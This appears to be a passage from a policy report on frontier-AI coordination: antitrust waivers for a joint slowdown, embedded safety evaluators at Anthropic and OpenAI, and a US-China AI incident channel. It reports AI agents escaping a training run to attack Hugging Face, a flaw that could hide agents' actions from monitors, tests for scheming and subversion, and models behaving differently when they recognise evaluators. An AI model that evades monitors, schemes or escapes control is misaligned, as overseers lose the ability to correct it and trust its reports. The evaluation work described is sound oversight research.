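Amodei had anticipated part of this problem, writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quote, he mentioned government mediation as another way to allow coordination.

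Accounts of what the companies want differ a good deal. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because those talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing development, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* points out.

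A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the exchange of information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on an effort to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Such a law would reduce the legal risk of the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges but not that of an agreement on the pace of development.

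The form of antitrust protection matters as much as its scope. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement, and its acting antitrust head has offered AI companies a meeting. But that wouldn't stop consumers from suing, and only Congress can remove that risk. Congress did something similar in the Defense Production Act, which gave competitors a defence against such suits if they coordinated under an agreement that the government had approved and was supervising. The government used the Act in 2020 so that medical suppliers could plan the distribution of scarce equipment.

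Critics see the request as an attempt to create a cartel. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time, because the regulations would keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

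David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that companies that want to slow down can simply do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. That is true, and Anthropic later delayed its own training without a waiver. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, and it risks a lawsuit if it asks them to commit to slowing down too. Felstead (2026) raised the same difficulty in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested that companies might pause together and verify each other's compliance.

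Former officials reply that companies don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. That is a good answer to a company that says it can't share a warning about a dangerous flaw, but a weaker one to Amodei, who wants to limit the rate of progress itself. Mondaq advises companies that collaborate on safety to keep making decisions independently, which they would give up by agreeing to limit their rate of progress.

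Defenders of regulation can answer the charge that it protects incumbents by citing the California law, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the extra costs. Exempting small companies also doesn't prevent large ones from colluding. Government supervision, published terms, an end date and a ban on discussing prices or customers would reduce that danger. An independent check that the companies were spending the extra time on safety would help customers judge what they were getting in return for slower progress.

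If Congress set the speed limit, the companies wouldn't need to agree on one or get a waiver to obey it. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it also binds companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. The companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit they might not be allowed to agree on among themselves, though Ferguson's suspicion about who benefits would apply to that request too.

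## Outside inspection of AI companies

A company decides what goes into its own system cards and incident reports, so a rival that wants to know what they leave out needs someone to inspect the company. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this directly, each running its own safety tests on the other's models.

### Testing a rival's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the interfaces they sell to software developers, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other's tests could run. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and, for comparison, its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious test, a version of Claude played users with strange or harmful requests.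 Claude also scored the conversations, nearly always without any indication of which model it was judging. The scores for helping with misuse are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

Anthropic found that no model was egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with its developer's intentions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On most tests, o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models.

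OpenAI published its half on the same day, 27 August. Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models*. Claude often declined to answer factual questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes. OpenAI also used 13 scenarios from the safety organisation Apollo Research to test for scheming, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that average scheming rates stayed below 25 percent.

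Anthropic's results are fairly believable, since it had no commercial reason to praise o3. They are less useful for ranking the companies, because Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Bowman and colleagues therefore avoid precise comparisons.

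The exercise revealed little that matters in a race. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company learned what the other was training or how careful it was internally. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company knows its rival's models less well than its own. To learn more, a company would have to let a competitor's staff examine unreleased models, which raises the same transparency–security trade-off that kept inspectors out of military sites. A third party that doesn't compete with the company could examine the models instead.

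### From short visits to desks inside the company

Outside testers used to work under restrictive terms. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, got better terms for a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. None of the companies had the right to approve METR's report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each could redact its own non-public information, and any participant could leave silently before approving the use of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because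 it disliked what METR found. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three people from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, two from METR and one from Redwood, examine its records. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

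METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

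In his September essay, Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. He promised evaluators at Anthropic about as much access as its own risk teams have, and the right to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic could redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day, 12 September, that his company would follow.

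On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could satisfy that wording by paying an auditor to review some documents for a week, so the accord seems to require much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

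Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

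METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the same week California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. It signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover any other runs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI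 has approved in advance.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo has published the fullest terms. It is sending six people for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

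- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to disable a monitor during internal use, which would contradict the third claim. If OpenAI has pre-approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo can discuss this with them straight away. Otherwise Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish anything based on what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from monitoring records. OpenAI may withhold records for security,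 intellectual property or technical reasons. If it also declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The four claims about subversion |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
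| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only after OpenAI is involved |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Its scope and access, and whether it disputes a redaction | What it couldn't assess, how redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to attest |

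Altman had spoken in September of "employee-like access", and many safety researchers said the November terms fell far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

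OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

That may well be true of the chosen claims. But an employee can also come across a problem that nobody assigned, and overhear colleagues worrying about it. The November terms mostly rule this out, so the critics are right that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. The assessments could still be good. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the critics about the commitment, considers all four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable. A team of six might also reach a firmer answer by investigating a narrow question than by having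 access to the whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

### Three dismissals

A few weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with outsiders. Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied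 doing. The third, Jasmine Wang, warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next, The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. In the same statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

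Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers disclosed. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since signed an agreement with METR, which counts against the strongest version of that fear, but the assignment is narrower than METR wanted.

The dismissals may still do harm if they frighten the remaining staff. If 20 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling an evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If caution lowers each employee's chance to 2 percent, the combined chance falls to 33 percent. This happens even if OpenAI had good reasons, because employees respond to what they think the reasons were. A company that has to dismiss someone for leaking could limit the damage by letting a neutral outsider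 review the evidence.

### What a rival could learn

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly so that others could confirm a slowdown. None of OpenAI's four November assignments covers how fast the company is moving, so a rival could not learn from them whether OpenAI has kept a promise to slow down. The rival may still learn whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its monitors work.

METR has looked at something closer to the pace of development at Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, on 5 November it published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about the risks of automated research. This kind of information can also make rivals race harder. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. That report worried people in the field about how close the leading companies were to recursive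 self-improvement, but a competitor could also take it as a reason to hurry.

Even when an evaluator asks the right question, its conclusion reduces a rival's suspicion only if the rival sees it, believes it and gets it soon enough to respond. The right to disclose redactions therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that evaluators would find such a problem 80 percent of the time and that the company would redact half of those findings. If evaluators can't disclose redactions, as in last summer's pilot at OpenAI, a report that mentions no problem still leaves about a 20 percent chance that there is one.

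Suppose evaluators can disclose redactions, and a company without a problem makes an important redaction 10 percent of the time. The rival's estimate of the chance that the company has a problem falls to 9 percent after a report with no problem and no redaction, and rises to 63 percent after a report with a redaction. Companies without a problem then have a good reason to redact as little as possible.

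Delay can be worked into the repeated game described earlier, in which mutual restraint pays 3 per period, cheating pays 5 and mutual defection pays 1. Suppose a company cheats until its rival responds. Let q be the chance that the rival ever learns of the cheating and believes it, and D the chance that the race is still going by then. If the company discounts the future only because the race may end, cheating is worth 5 − 4qD per period on average. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating doesn't pay when

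qD ≥ 1/2.

If the race has an even chance of ending within any given year, D is 0.79 after four months, the length of Apollo's pilot, and q must be at least 0.63 to deter cheating. If the evaluator finds the cheating, the report makes it clear, and the rival believes it, each with a probability of 80 percent, q is only 0.51, which is too low. With 90 percent at each step, q is 0.73, which is enough. METR and Redwood's public summary came ten weeks after their summer pilot ended. If Apollo's report took as long, the required q would rise to 0.72. In a race with an even chance of ending within four months, a report after four months would deter cheating only if q were 1.

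METR has proposed that developers commit to timely publication. An evaluator could also first give rivals a short answer to one agreed question and provide the full report later, though none of the published terms provides for this.

### Whether a rival would believe it

Money is one of several reasons a rival has to doubt an evaluator's independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's independence requirement excludes evaluators that own its shares or take its funding,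 according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

Other ties are harder to rule out. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to develop tests for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Companies also choose their evaluators, so even an unpaid one risks not being invited back if it is harsh.

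Working alongside a company's staff may make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Banks face the same problem with their resident examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR's team. Replacing the team regularly would help, but it would also remove people who had learned how the company works.

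METR's record offers some reassurance. In May 2026, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much more access five months later. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, a finding that is easier to believe because METR has also criticised the company in public.

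The companies also have a reason for distrust. METR works inside several of them, and they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. METR (2026) says its researchers can see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, and that it restricts which programs its computers can run. It also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems from outside. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If an evaluator leaked one company's secrets to another, the arrangement would probably collapse.

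A rival also needs to compare one company's report with another's. Using the same evaluator helps, and METR's pilot in early 2026 put four companies through one process. But METR now has broad access at Anthropic and access to only one training run at OpenAI, so if it found more problems at Anthropic, the reason might only be that it had looked in more places. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations adds that a model's results also depend on the software around it. Anthropic had seen this when OpenAI's models struggled with Anthropic's tools. Evaluators would have to agree on a minimum set of questions, records and interviews before anyone could rank companies by the findings.

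### When the model notices the evaluator

Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behave differently depending on who they think is using them. Its researchers gave models the same tasks and changed only the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models reasoned at greater length and answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do this visibly, and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

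Embedded evaluators can read records of what models did during ordinary work, which gives them an advantage over outside testers. Apollo's third claim concerns this advantage. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that samples of past behaviour don't help evaluators anticipate new problems, which is a good reason to keep testing as well.

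Reading the records is also a huge job. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the output of the AI agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If evaluators use a company's own models to read its records, a rival has to trust those models too. Evaluators could have a different developer's model repeat part of the work, but the company would then have to let a competitor's model read its secrets, unless the company could run that model on its own premises.

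## Hotlines and incident warnings between governments

If AI agents from an American company broke into the control system of a Chinese port, Beijing would have to decide within hours or days whether it was under attack, long before any evaluator could publish a report. Governments have handled similar problems with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as hotlines and advance notice. These measures are meant to keep one side from mistaking the other's accident or exercise for an attack, and they don't limit either side's capability. In November 1983, for example, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how far Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

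Rivals can agree on hotlines and incident warnings with very little trust, since neither side gives up a weapon. They can also drop these measures easily, as War on the Rocks, an American military affairs publication, points out in an analysis of AI talks between the United States and China.

### Three Cold War examples

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter in which Khrushchev offered Kennedy a way out took about half a day to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line between Moscow and Washington the following August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give leaders time to think and translators less chance to make mistakes. Either leader could use it whenever he judged a situation urgent, and operators sent test messages every hour.

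The best evidence that the hotline between Washington and Moscow worked comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and an American carrier launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Premier Kosygin where the planes were going and why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria.

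The hotline did not guarantee that messages were true. When President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. The troops had just killed that government's leader, and Carter publicly called the explanation false.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with smaller dangers, such as collisions between warships. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely for years, and in May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer Walker two days in a row. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. They signalled their manoeuvres with flags, lights or radio, and the two navies gave three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval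 attachés passed on complaints, and officers met every year to review them.

American officials counted more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year by the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the annual meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again. The agreement worked mainly because neither navy wanted a collision. Moscow did want one in February 1988, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet waters in the Black Sea.

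In September 1986, 35 states agreed in Stockholm on rules for military exercises in Europe. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers from all the other states if it involved at least 17,000 troops. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, and the host couldn't refuse and had to admit inspectors within 36 hours. The Politburo had argued about these inspections of conventional forces that August. They make Stockholm unusual, because most confidence-building measures include no verification.

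American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and other governments soon carried out their own inspections. Large exercises became rarer over the next few years, but the rules were only part of the reason, because Gorbachev was also cutting his army at the time.

A successor to these rules, the Vienna Document, set a lower threshold of 13,000 troops for inviting observers. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise that Western officials thought was several times larger. In February 2022 Ukraine used the rules to ask Russia to explain its troops near the border. Russia didn't answer, and invaded within two weeks. Confidence-building measures can't stop a government that intends to attack. But War on the Rocks argues that departures from agreed behaviour can provide early warning, and Russia's silence was a warning of this kind.

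### When an AI accident crosses a border

Suppose the agents in the port's network escaped from a training run, and nobody in Washington sent them there. To keep this from becoming a crisis, someone has to detect the intrusion, trace its source, warn the other government, show that it was unintended and stop it.

A company may be slow to detect an attack by its own AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. Its government may learn of the attack later still, because the disclosure laws in California and New York allow developers at least a day to report it. Identifying the source is no easier for the victim, who may see only traffic from rented servers in a third country.

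A warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

A message about an incident reassures the other government much more if it arrives before that government has noticed the incident. An attacker would rarely reveal an operation that early, but would readily call it an accident afterwards.

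| What China hears | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | China's new estimate that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before it notices the intrusion | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| An explanation only after it complains | 50% | 75% | 39% |
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | 46% |

The late explanation leaves China more suspicious than it was at the start. A better warning system would make a late explanation look even more suspicious. If American companies warned China in time after 80 percent of accidents and explained late after only 15 percent, a late explanation would raise the estimate to 68 percent. Governments that set up a channel therefore also need their companies to detect accidents quickly.

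Proving that an intrusion was unintended is probably the hardest step. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would help but says it is unclear how either government could convince the other that it wasn't attacking. The company could hand over its records of the training run, but they might reveal how it trains its models, and China might suspect the records were fake. If the company had regularly given hashes of its records to a neutral body, it could at least show that it hadn't altered them afterwards.

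The United States could offer stronger evidence by helping to end the intrusion. It could tell China which accounts the agents had taken over, which servers they were using and which flaws had let them in. An attacker that revealed these would lose its way back into the network, which makes the disclosure more credible. But the company must be sure that it has found every agent. If the United States announces that they have all been shut down while an overlooked group is still at work, the mistake will look like a lie.

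AI can also cause a crisis by giving a government false information. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at the US military's Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rechecked the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells the story from CNN and says that CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

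A hotline would probably not have prevented this. If the report had been true, asking Beijing about the cargo would have warned the smugglers. Hotlines work best when a government wants to explain its own conduct, and less well when it suspects the other side and wants to preserve surprise.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

CNN broke the story about the ship on 18 September. Two days later, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York to discuss AI, among other subjects. Huxiu links the two events because of their dates, but neither government has confirmed a connection, and two days seems too short for either to have come up with the idea.

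President Xi visited Washington that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in wording. The White House called the regular dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

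Bessent had described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Trump wanted much less transparency than that. He told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. None of this would slow either country down, though better testing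 might make the race somewhat less dangerous.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between the two countries, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. So far, however, the understanding rests on one official's account of a conversation, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how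 anyone would monitor compliance.

The officials' dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place, or account of what the officials decided.

Much about the channel remains undefined:

- **What counts as an incident.** Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.
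- **Who decides that an incident is serious enough to report.** Huxiu describes this as the main disagreement, because China doesn't want the United States to set the threshold alone.
- **Who answers, and what happens after an alert.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither in the public statements.
- **When the channel opens, and what information each side must share.** InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported in September that the White House had given no starting date.

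The threshold for reporting an incident matters. A British research organisation, CLTR, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, according to Huxiu. If the two governments reported every such case, they would exchange about ten alerts a day, and officials might soon stop reading them carefully. If they reported only incidents that had already done great damage, the warnings would come too late to reassure anyone.

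### China's record with military hotlines

Supporters of the new arrangements hope that regular contact will make later agreements easier. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this case in its title. The Cold War offers some support. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange messages about missiles and other dangers. The centers later handled the notifications required by the INF, START and New START treaties, so inspectors and officials didn't have to build a communication system from nothing. The Stockholm inspections likewise came just before the much more intrusive ones under the INF Treaty. But both resulted from Gorbachev's change of policy, so the sequence doesn't show that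 the first led to the second.

China's record gives more reason for doubt. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, and Chinese officials didn't return the American ambassador's calls for hours. The two countries had signed an agreement on military maritime consultation three years earlier. They added a direct telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but China suspended military exchanges in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts resumed only after the two presidents met that November. In July 2024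 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, again over Taiwan.

Each time, China withdrew from contact to protest against American policy, when a misunderstanding was more likely than usual. Chinese strategists have long objected that safety arrangements help American forces operate close to China's coast, and have compared them to seat belts for speeding drivers. The objection is partly self-serving, but safety arrangements could encourage militaries to take more risks. Suppose two militaries have ten dangerous encounters a year, each with a 2 percent chance of escalating. The chance of at least one escalation is then 18 percent. If a hotline halves the danger of each encounter but makes commanders confident enough to have thirty a year, the chance rises to 26 percent. The hotline reduces the overall risk only if the number of encounters less than doubles.

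An AI channel could give the same false comfort if companies or governments took more risks with their agents because they thought they could explain an accident. Another danger, according to War on the Rocks, is that negotiating such measures becomes an end in itself. Politicians could also point to the dialogue as proof that they were dealing with the race, even though it limits nothing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

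These dangers justify modest expectations of the channel, but it is still worth having. A prompt warning could prevent a serious mistake even between governments that agree on nothing else, and so far the two sides have kept talking through other disputes. In early September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and in November Washington tightened its chip controls, but neither dispute stopped the leaders' meetings. Their militaries held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

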